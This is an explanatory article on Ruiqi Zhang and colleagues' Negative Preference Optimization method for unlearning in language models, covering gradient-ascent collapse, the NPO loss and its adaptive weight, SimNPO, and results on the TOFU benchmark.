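# Negative Preference Optimization: Ruiqi Zhang's method for unlearning in language models

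## Unlearning and the collapse caused by gradient ascent

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a training loss that makes a language model forget chosen parts of its training data. Ruiqi Zhang, Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei introduced it in April 2024 and published it later that year at the Conference on Language Modeling. They proposed it as a replacement for gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, which tends to wreck the model's other abilities.

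Zhang was a statistics student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Peter Bartlett and Song Mei. He and Lin contributed equally to the paper, and Zhang's name comes first because he was the more junior of the two, according to the paper. His web page also lists theoretical work on how transformers learn from examples in their prompts and on gradient descent in logistic regression, along with a paper on unlearning in image-generating models. According to the page, he planned to join the trading firm Citadel Securities as a quantitative researcher in April 2026.

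The NPO paper gives practical reasons for unlearning. Language models can reproduce private information and copyrighted text, and they might help someone make a biological weapon. Privacy law in some places also gives people a "right to be forgotten", which is hard to honor once a model has been trained on their data.

### The retrained model as a standard

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been part of its training. The examples to forget make up the forget set, and all the other training examples make up the retain set. The standard of success is the retrained model, which is a model trained on the retain set alone. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, state the goal as a distance. For $m$ test inputs, unlearning succeeds if the predictions of the unlearned model $\theta_u$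 and the retrained model $\theta_r$ satisfy

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\|\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\mathrm{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\right\|_2^2\le\varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Retraining meets this standard trivially, but few developers could do the computation it requires for each request. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case in which a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article wants a model to stop answering questions about them. Retraining a large model for that one person would be disproportionate. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) estimate that unlearning takes about one 3,500,000th of the computation of retraining for a model with 2.7 billion parameters.

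An unlearned model should perform on the forget set like a model retrained without it, which can still get some of those examples right by guessing or by generalizing from similar examples that remain. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, consider a classifier and a randomly chosen forget set $\mathcal{F}$. They show that the probability that the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set differs from its accuracy on fresh test data by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2|\mathcal{F}|\varepsilon^2)$. With 1,000 forgotten examples and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3%. An unlearned classifier that does badly on such a forget set has therefore overshot the target.

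Researchers also dispute whether the target is well defined. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then ran identical unlearning on each. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by more than 20% with the order of training, and forgetting was slowest when the forget set had come last. For gradient ascent on linear models, they proved that two models trained on the same data in different orders diverge exponentially during unlearning, so they cannot both end up near the same retrained model. They observed the same divergence with NPO in experiments. The result covers methods that use only the forget set and leaves open what methods with access to the retain set could do.

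### Training in reverse

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimizes the prediction loss, which is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the training examples. Gradient ascent (GA) flips the sign and uses only the forget set $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}$. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right],$$

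which is the same as climbing the ordinary loss. The reasoning is simple enough: training put these answers into the model by lowering their loss, so raising the loss should take them out again.

Early results with gradient ascent were encouraging, and larger models seemed to tolerate it better. Jang and colleagues used it to make GPT-Neo models, an open family of language models, forget 32 memorized passages at a time. The largest model's average accuracy on nine language tests slipped from 52.3% to 51.9%. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and its score on dialogue tasks dropped from 9.4 to 2.6. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) chose gradient ascent partly because they expected a large model to have enough capacity to tolerate an operation that would be too disruptive for a small classifier. They also chose it because it needs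 no examples of good answers and avoids second derivatives, which require too much computation at this scale.

Gradient ascent is only loosely analogous to running training backwards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, points out that the outcome of training a large network depends on the path taken, so a few uphill steps on the forget set do not retrace it. The objective also differs from that of retraining without the forget set. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, split the full training loss into a retain part $\mathcal{R}$, which includes a penalty on large parameters, and a forget part $\mathcal{F}$. The original model minimizes $\mathcal{R}+\mathcal{F}$ and the retrained model minimizes $\mathcal{R}$. Gradient ascent with a retain loss minimizes $\mathcal{R}-\rho\mathcal{F}$ for some positive $\rho$, and plain gradient ascent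 leaves out $\mathcal{R}$ altogether. Retraining corresponds to $\rho=0$, which removes the pressure toward the forgotten answers without adding pressure against them.

### Catastrophic collapse

Zhang and his co-authors used the term catastrophic collapse for the rapid loss of a model's general abilities during unlearning. They traced it to the gradient-ascent loss, which has no lower bound. As the probability of an answer approaches zero, its logarithm, and with it the loss, falls toward minus infinity. The ordinary prediction loss cannot go below zero because no probability exceeds 1, and training slows as the loss approaches that limit.

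This would matter less if the steps shrank on the way down. The paper uses a toy classifier to show that they do not. The classifier chooses among $K$ classes, each with its own parameter vector $\theta_k$, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(x^\top\theta_y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(x^\top\theta_k)}.$$

The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the vector of the labeled class is

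$$\nabla_{\theta_y}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\left(1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)x.$$

In ordinary training the factor in front of $x$ works as a brake, because it goes to zero as the model becomes sure of the right answer. In gradient ascent it works the other way round. When the probability of the answer has fallen to 1%, the factor is 0.99. At one in a million it is 0.999999. An example that the model has already forgotten thus goes on producing a gradient of practically constant size. With learning rate $\eta$, every further step lowers the score $x^\top\theta_y$ by almost $\eta\|x\|^2$, and the distance the model has drifted grows in proportion to the number of steps. (NPO multiplies each example's gradient by a weight that fades as the example is forgotten.)

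The damage spreads because examples share parameters. In the toy classifier, any other input $x'$ uses the same vector $\theta_y$, so each step changes its score for class $y$ by about $-\eta\,x^\top x'$. The score falls most for inputs that resemble the forgotten one. In a language model, the classes are words and pieces of words, and most of those in a forget-set answer are ordinary ones that also appear in other answers.

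Zhang and his co-authors observed the collapse on the 5% task of TOFU, in which a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters has to forget ten of 200 invented authors. Model utility, the benchmark's combined score for everything the model should keep, quickly fell to zero. Forget quality, the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, rose briefly and then became tiny. It never reached 0.05, the threshold for success. Adding ordinary training on the retain set did not prevent this rise and fall.

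Forget quality measures how closely an unlearned model resembles the retrained model, so it can fall even when the unlearned model no longer gives the forgotten answers. The retrained model still writes fluent sentences about authors it knows nothing about, while models unlearned by gradient ascent tend to produce repeated words or gibberish. During unlearning, their behavior gets near the retrained model's and then moves away from it.

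Later work has confirmed the account. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that under plain gradient ascent, loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, model utility ended at 0.000 and the output degenerated into noise. The paper excluded gradient ascent from its comparison of 14 other methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". The collapse can be abrupt. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored about 0.87 on recall of planted facts after 100 steps of gradient ascent, but zero on all 360 test questions after 400 steps. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity Prevails*, a follow-up to NPO that Zhang co-wrote, also attribute the collapse to a failure to control how far the model moves from its starting point.

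### Why stopping early is unreliable

In practice, users of gradient ascent have to stop training before the damage sets in, which can happen soon. On TOFU's easiest task, forgetting two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. Zhang and his co-authors found no pattern in the best stopping point, which varied from case to case.

Jang and colleagues stopped unlearning once the model completed a passage no better than text it had never seen. For their largest model, this meant predicting about 34% of the next tokens correctly and scoring low on a stricter test of extraction. This rule detects when a passage is no longer extractable, but it doesn't limit how much the model loses before then. Ten runs that each removed a single passage ended at different times, and their effects on other abilities varied enormously. Ten passes over eight passages of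 Enron emails lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 0.4 points, while the same treatment with patent backgrounds lowered it by 4.5. Forgetting 128 passages at once substantially damaged models of every size. Splitting them into four groups of 32 and forgetting one group after another avoided nearly all of the damage, which suggests that the procedure matters as much as the amount of text.

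Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that the underlying difficulty with gradient ascent is that it has no target loss at which to stop. Examples unlearn at different rates, so each would need its own target. They compared 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained ones over many settings of the learning rate and the number of steps. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. When the forget set was just ten random images, some runs seemed to work, but identifying them required a comparison with retrained models, and anyone who has a retrained model doesn't need unlearning.

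Even knowing the target loss would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues made small networks forget one class of handwritten digit and matched each method's forget-set loss to that of the retrained model. The networks still differed widely in their outputs and in their accuracy on the forgotten class.

In some cases no stopping time helps. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analyze logistic regression in which some forget and retain examples affect the same parameter. The unlearning method combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. Removing the forget set can increase the share of the data made up by the retain examples that affect this parameter, so retraining would raise the parameter. For forget sets in a certain range of sizes, the combined method lowers it instead. The first step then moves the model away from the retrained one, and leaving the model alone would have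 been better.

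## The NPO loss and how it slows the damage

The fading weight that distinguishes NPO from gradient ascent comes from preference optimization, a family of methods that train language models on human judgments about which of two answers is better.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The older way to use such judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model that scores answers to match the human choices. They then train the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which replaces both stages with a single loss.

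For a reward $r(x,y)$, the model that best balances reward and penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Both answers share the prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference. Only language-model probabilities remain. Write $R(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. DPO fits the model to the recorded choices by minimizing

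$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta R(y_w)-\beta R(y_l)\big)\right].$$

The gradient of this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one. It also gives each pair a weight, which is large while the model ranks the two answers wrongly and small once it ranks them correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make the model degenerate, and gradient ascent also lacks such a weight.

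### Removing the preferred answer

A forget set contains answers to avoid and no better alternatives. A developer could supply "I don't know" as the preferred answer each time, but a retrained model would usually invent something fluent instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, instead deleted the preferred-answer term from the DPO loss and rescaled what was left:

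$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The reference model is the model before unlearning began, and $\beta$ is called the inverse temperature. The deletion breaks the derivation behind DPO, because there is no second answer to compare and $Z(x)$ no longer cancels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore call the step heuristic in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*. The case for NPO thus depends on how the loss behaves in training.

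### The adaptive weight

For one example, let $R$ stand for $R(y)$, which is now the change in the answer's log-probability since unlearning began. It starts at zero and becomes negative as the model forgets. The loss for the example is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta R})$, and its derivative with respect to $R$ is

$$W_\theta(x,y)=\frac{2e^{\beta R}}{1+e^{\beta R}}=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}.$$

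The reference model never changes, so the gradient of $R$ is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$, and

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[W_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The NPO update is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by an adaptive weight $W_\theta$. The weight starts at 1 for any $\beta$ and approaches zero as the answer's probability does. If an answer becomes more likely than it was originally, its weight rises above 1 but stays below 2.

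Gradient ascent is the limiting case of NPO as $\beta$ nears zero. In that limit, $e^{\beta R}$ nears 1, every weight stays close to 1, and the loss for the example approaches $R+\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2$. The second term grows without limit but does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not affect training. $R$ differs from the gradient-ascent loss only by the constant $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

A common setting is $\beta=0.1$. It is the default in OpenUnlearning, a public code library, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used it in their tests of NPO. At that value the two methods compare as follows:

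| Fall in the answer's log-probability | NPO weight | NPO loss | Gradient-ascent weight | Change in gradient-ascent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 6.3 | 1 | −10 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 1 | −50 |

With $\beta=0.1$, NPO still applies about half of the original push after an answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, which makes the answer about 22,000 times less likely. After a fall of 50, the push is almost gone. The weight on the push reaches one half after a fall of $(\log 3)/\beta$, which is about 11 for this $\beta$. After a fall of 10, the weight would be about 0.0001 with $\beta=1$ and 0.95 with $\beta=0.01$.

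### How fast the model drifts

Zhang and colleagues proved a theorem about the speed of the drift in binary logistic regression, where the model gives label 1 the probability $\sigma(x^\top\theta)$. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ minimizes either the gradient-ascent loss or the NPO loss on $n$ forget examples, with no retain loss. The theorem assumes that:

- there are at least as many dimensions as forget examples, and the inputs are linearly independent;
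- the starting parameters and the lengths of the inputs lie within fixed bounds;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with the inner product of any two at most a constant divided by $n$;
- for NPO, the learning rate is at most 1.

The theorem measures drift by how far the scores of the forget examples have moved after $t$ steps:

$$D_t=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^\top(\theta_t-\theta_0)\right)^2}.$$

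Under gradient ascent, $D_t$ lies between two constant multiples of $\eta t/\sqrt{n}$, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps. Under NPO it lies between $C_1\sqrt{n}\log(1+C_2\eta t/n)$ and $C_1\sqrt{n}\log(1+C_3\eta t/n)$, where the constants depend on $\beta$ and on the bounds above.

The proof follows the score of each example separately, which near-orthogonality permits because a step on one input hardly moves the others. Take an example with label 1 and let $b$ be the change in its score. Each gradient-ascent step lowers $b$ by an amount that stays between two fixed multiples of $\eta/n$, which gives linear drift. NPO multiplies the step by the adaptive weight, and in this model the weight is proportional to $e^{\beta b}$, up to constants. The steps therefore follow the differential equation

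$$b'(t)=-c\,e^{\beta b(t)},\qquad b(0)=0,$$

where $c$ is a constant multiple of $\eta/n$. Its solution is

$$b(t)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta c t).$$

In the proof, the actual sequence of steps stays between two such curves with different values of $c$. With $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the score falls by 24 after 100 steps, by 46 after 1,000 and by 69 after 10,000. At a constant speed of 1, it would fall by 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

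The theorem is suggestive at best for language models. It bounds movement only on the forget set and does not cover performance on everything else, which is where catastrophic collapse does its harm. A language model is not linear in its parameters, and twenty questions about the same invented author are unlikely to act as nearly orthogonal inputs. In practice, unlearning also uses a different optimizer, AdamW, which rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients and can partly undo the effect of a shrinking weight. Slower drift also doesn't mean that the model ends up near the retrained one, and the drift in the theorem still has no limit under NPO.

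A small experiment in the same paper suggests that the pattern does not depend on all of these assumptions. The researchers trained a classifier with 128 parameters and made it forget 200 examples while keeping 1,000 others. The theorem does not apply here because there are more forget examples than parameters. Gradient ascent still diverged from the retrained model on the retain set, with or without a retain loss, while NPO with a retain loss (NPO+RT) moved away slowly and then leveled off, even though its learning rate was ten times as high. When the researchers lowered $\beta$, NPO's path converged to that of gradient ascent, as the limit predicts.

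*Simplicity Prevails* later reported that the distance between a Llama 2 model and its original grew roughly logarithmically during NPO unlearning and much faster under gradient ascent. There is still no general proof. *IMU* (2025), a paper on a rival weighting scheme, derives bounds on drift for both methods and shows where the weights enter those bounds, but explicitly does not rank the methods by speed.

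### Whether the loss is bounded

In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) dispute that NPO avoids the unbounded loss of gradient ascent (GA). They argue in an appendix that once $\pi_\theta$ is far below $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the NPO loss behaves like $-\beta^{-1}\log\pi_\theta$, "inheriting the same unbounded growth as GA".

This contradicts the formula they print just before it. When the ratio $r = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is small, $\log(1+r^\beta)$ is close to $r^\beta$, so the loss is close to $\frac{2}{\beta}r^\beta$ and tends to zero as $r$ does. In the example above it had fallen to 0.13. The loss behaves like a logarithm only when $r$ is far above 1, which means that the model gives the answer it was supposed to forget a much higher probability than the reference model does. Wang, Wang and colleagues give zero as the lower bound, and *CUNO* (2026), a paper on unlearning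 in graph neural networks, includes a proposition that NPO's gradient approaches zero on forgotten examples while that of gradient ascent does not.

Gu and his co-authors are right that the optimization has no natural end. No finite parameters bring the loss to zero, so the gradient never vanishes and the parameters keep changing. They also point out that a model can make an answer less likely by raising the scores of unrelated words, and a lower bound on the loss doesn't prevent this. After NPO unlearning on biosecurity texts, they found that a model's correct answers on a test of world knowledge fell from 1,591 to 53, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 58.5 to 43.7. The early steps of NPO might explain this damage, but an unbounded loss cannot, since NPO's loss has a lower bound.

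### Reference-model bias

*Simplicity Prevails*, which NPO's inventors Zhang, Lin and Mei wrote with other researchers, makes the main criticism of the mechanism. It traces two weaknesses of NPO to its use of the reference model as a baseline.

The unlearned model starts as a copy of the reference model, so every weight starts at exactly 1 and NPO starts as gradient ascent. On TOFU's 5% task, the weights varied during the first pass through the forget set, but most were still close to 1, and model utility dropped sharply in the early passes. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) reports that on the same task the average weight fell to almost zero soon after the first pass, and that the loss and the measures of remaining knowledge then barely changed. This suggests that the weight works largely as automatic early stopping, so the user doesn't have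 to choose when to stop, but the forgetting may be incomplete.

The other weakness is that NPO reduces an example's weight according to how far its probability has fallen from the reference model's, regardless of where it started. Suppose that one answer starts at a log-probability of −2 because the model has memorized it, another starts at −50, and a retrained model would put both near −50. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO keeps pushing each answer down until its log-probability has fallen by several tens. That is about right for the memorized answer, but the other didn't need to fall at all. A larger $\beta$ would push the second answer down less but leave the first partly memorized.

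*Simplicity Prevails* tests this by fine-tuning a model on only half of the forget set, then making it unlearn both halves. After NPO, forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorized. The setup is artificial, since nobody needs to unlearn data that was never in training, but NPO clearly failed on the memorized half.

The evidence on answer length is weaker. When the researchers split the forget set by length, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter answers and 0.81 on the longer ones, both far above the 0.05 threshold. Forget quality is a p-value, and p-values vary widely between 0 and 1 when two models behave alike, so the difference could be chance.

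There is reason to expect such a gap, however, because the gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum of contributions from each of its tokens. By a rough calculation in the paper's appendix, which ignores the reference model and assumes a small $\beta$, the number of steps NPO needs to lower the average token probability to a given level is inversely proportional to the answer's length. By this estimate, long answers are forgotten before short ones, so no single stopping point suits both.

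For each forget example, Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared the direction of the unlearning step with the directions that would raise the loss on the forget set and on the retain set. NPO tended to give large weights to examples whose removal did little harm elsewhere, which helps to explain why it preserves more than gradient ascent, but those examples also contributed less to forgetting. Some examples that the model could have forgotten with little harm received small weights, and some whose removal was harmful received weights of around one half. To fix this, the researchers computed the NPO weight for each token instead of each answer, which improved on NPO in most of their TOFU comparisons.

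### SimNPO

Simply deleting the reference model from NPO does not work. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=0$ the adaptive weight becomes a constant, and the method is gradient ascent again. *Simplicity Prevails* instead borrows from *SimPO* (2024), a variant of DPO that scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. The resulting method, SimNPO, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{FG}}}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right],$$

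where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero, because raising it lowered model utility. The weight on the gradient-ascent step is then

$$W'_\theta(x,y)=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

The quantity $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so the first factor depends on how probable a typical token is under the model. With $\beta=2.5$, the factor is 0.87 when that mean is 0.9, 0.30 when it is 0.5 and 0.006 when it is 0.1. An answer with low token probabilities thus gets almost no weight from the first step on, whereas NPO would start it at full weight. The values of $\beta$ for the two methods are not comparable, because SimNPO's division by length shrinks the exponent. On the 5% task, the researchers searched between 0.05 and 0.2 for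 NPO and between 1.5 and 3.5 for SimNPO.

The factor $1/|y|$ cancels the advantage that long answers have under NPO. By the same rough calculation, the number of steps SimNPO needs no longer depends on length. In training, SimNPO's weights favored short answers during the first two passes and then evened out, while NPO's were more uniform at first and diverged later. *SimPO* used length normalization for a different purpose, because without it training rewarded long answers for being long and the model learned to produce longer text.

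Part of the improvement comes from length normalization alone. As $\beta$ goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each example's loss divided by the example's length. Combined with a retain loss, this version had much better forget quality on TOFU than the same method without the division. A synthetic test also supports this. The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model on random sequences of states and had it forget two kinds, one 20 states long and the other five. When the methods were matched to a retrained model on forgetting the short sequences, NPO did more damage than SimNPO to the sequences the model was meant to keep.

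SimNPO also scored higher than NPO on the full benchmarks, but it has no equivalent of NPO's theorem on drift. Like NPO, it makes the model forget by moving it away from its original state, and the SimNPO paper accepts that some loss of utility is inevitable with this approach.

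## What the TOFU experiments showed

The theorem on drift does not cover language models, so the evidence that NPO works on them comes from experiments. Most of these use TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, for which Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. These invented authors could not have appeared in any model's original training data, so a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning on the 4,000 question–answer pairs. Fine-tuning raises Llama 2's score on ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording a response contains, from 0.36 to 0.98.

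In an early version of the TOFU dataset with 50 authors, GPT-4 wrote most of them as born in the 1970s with a "magical" style, and it used words like "shadows" and "tides" in their book titles. To keep these patterns out of the data, the researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance and took keywords for the titles from a list of real books.

The three standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). A method's computation may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, so the method cannot train on the whole retain set again.

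### The Truth Ratio and forget quality

The Truth Ratio measures whether a model still prefers a correct answer to similar wrong ones. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. The model may have memorized the exact sentence from training, so the benchmark uses a paraphrase $\tilde a$, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction". It also uses five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ with the same template, one of which replaces the genre with romance. For a question $q$,

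$$R_{\mathrm{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where the exponents correct for the number of tokens in each answer. If the corrected probability is 0.8 for the right answer and averages 0.4 for the wrong ones, the ratio is 0.5. A model that cannot tell which genre is right has a ratio near 1. On the 5% task, *Simplicity Prevails* reports an average of 0.49 on the forget set before unlearning and 0.66 for the retrained model.

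To get forget quality, the benchmark computes the Truth Ratio of every forget-set question under the unlearned model and under the retrained model. It then compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is

$$D=\sup_r\left|F_{\mathrm{unlearned}}(r)-F_{\mathrm{retrained}}(r)\right|.$$

Here $F(r)$ is the share of questions with a ratio of at most $r$, so $D$ is the largest gap between the two curves. Forget quality is the p-value of the test, which is the probability of getting a gap at least this large by chance if both collections came from the same distribution. A value of 0.30 gives no good reason to think the models differ, while a value of 0.001 means they almost certainly do. For Llama 2 models trained with and without the 10% forget set, Maini and colleagues got a p-value of about $2\times10^{-19}$.

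TOFU's test of forgetting uses the Truth Ratio rather than the plain probability of an answer because two models retrained with different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities. It also doesn't compare only means or medians, since that can miss differences in the shape of a distribution.

### Model utility

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the probability of the correct answer, ROUGE and a rescaled Truth Ratio, each measured on the retain set, questions about real authors and questions about general world facts. Because the mean is harmonic, one very low score pulls it down sharply. Eight scores of 0.6 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary mean of 0.53 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. An undamaged Llama 2 model has a utility of only 0.62 because several of its nine scores are below 0.6, so 0.62 is the practical ceiling.

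### Results on the standard tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all 200 authors, unlearned for ten epochs (passes through the forget set) and averaged the results over five random seeds. On the 5% task, ten epochs amount to only about 60 gradient steps. They compared NPO with:

- gradient ascent alone, with a retain loss (GA+RT), or with a penalty for departing from the reference model's predictions on the retain set (GA+KL);
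- IDK+RT, which trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "I don't know" and adds a retain loss;
- DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, alone or with either of the additions used for gradient ascent;
- Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a preference method that does not need paired answers, alone or with a retain loss.

Maini and colleagues had found that none of their four baseline methods could pass a forget quality of 0.05, even on the 1% task. Zhang and his co-authors tested the model after every gradient step on this task and found that some baselines did pass, while three versions of NPO reached nearly perfect forget quality with competitive utility. On the 5% task, only the NPO-based methods passed. On the 10% task, every baseline failed, and only NPO+RT passed while largely keeping its utility. NPO's forget quality also leveled off after several epochs, while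 gradient ascent's peaked and then collapsed.

The NPO paper shows these results as plots. *Simplicity Prevails* gives figures from its own runs with the same model, in which both NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss:

| Method | Forget quality, 5% task | Model utility, 5% task | Forget quality, 10% task | Model utility, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00 | $2\times10^{-16}$ | 0.00 |
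| GA+RT | $4\times10^{-9}$ | 0.56 | $4\times10^{-15}$ | 0.54 |
| IDK+RT | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 0.57 | $3\times10^{-14}$ | 0.54 |
| NPO+RT | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

GA+RT, IDK+RT and NPO+RT have almost the same utility, so the retain loss seems to preserve much of it. NPO+RT differs greatly from the other two in forget quality.

The comparison between NPO and SimNPO is closer. The researchers tuned $\beta$ and the weight of the retain loss for both, and on the 5% task they allowed NPO up to 20 epochs and SimNPO ten. Both methods pass easily, and their p-values of 0.79 and 0.99 are not meaningfully different. SimNPO's clearest advantage is on the 10% task, where its utility matches the original model's.

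Model utility also understates how much the model forgot about the 190 authors it was supposed to remember. After NPO unlearning on the 5% task, ROUGE on the retain set, which covers those authors, fell from 0.98 to 0.47, not far above the 0.36 that Llama 2 gets without having seen any of them. ROUGE on general facts barely moved, from 0.91 to 0.90. Utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.57 because some other scores rose, such as the probability of correct answers about real authors and general facts. SimNPO did only somewhat better, with a retain-set ROUGE of 0.54.

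The sampled outputs vary in readability. In the samples from Zhang and his co-authors, NPO+RT answers forget-set questions with fluent false statements in the style of the training data, and answers other questions correctly. Models trained to say "I don't know" tended to say it in reply to common-sense questions too. In the samples in *Simplicity Prevails*, however, NPO's output is repetitive and contains stray German words such as "Hinweis". When asked about the style of the invented author Raven Marais, the models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO both repeated the word "running".

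### How the retain loss helps forgetting

Zhang and his co-authors varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, as expected. Forget quality also rose until the weight reached about 2, and then it fell. The initial rise in forget quality is less expected, since the retain loss pulls the model back toward its training data.

Zhang and coauthors conjecture that the retain loss preserves the templates and grammar of the answers while NPO removes the particular facts. On this account, the model gives fluent answers with the wrong names and dates, as a retrained model does, whereas NPO alone also damages the language and so moves the model away from the retrained one. The later decline probably occurs because NPO contributes too little to each update when the retain loss is large. With AdamW, changing the weights on the two losses alters their balance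 but not the overall speed of training.

The researchers also measured how far the model's predictions on the forget set moved from those of the reference model. This distance exploded under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO, which suggests that more change is not always better. Some earlier methods deliberately maximized this distance, which the researchers consider a mistake.

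### Forgetting up to 90% of the data

Zhang and his co-authors then extended the benchmark to larger forget sets. NPO+RT was the only method to exceed a forget quality of 0.05 when forgetting 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50%, with equal weights on the two losses, its forget quality was only about 0.001, still far better than that of the other methods. Raising the weight of the retain loss to 5 brought forget quality above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 achieved the same when forgetting 90%.

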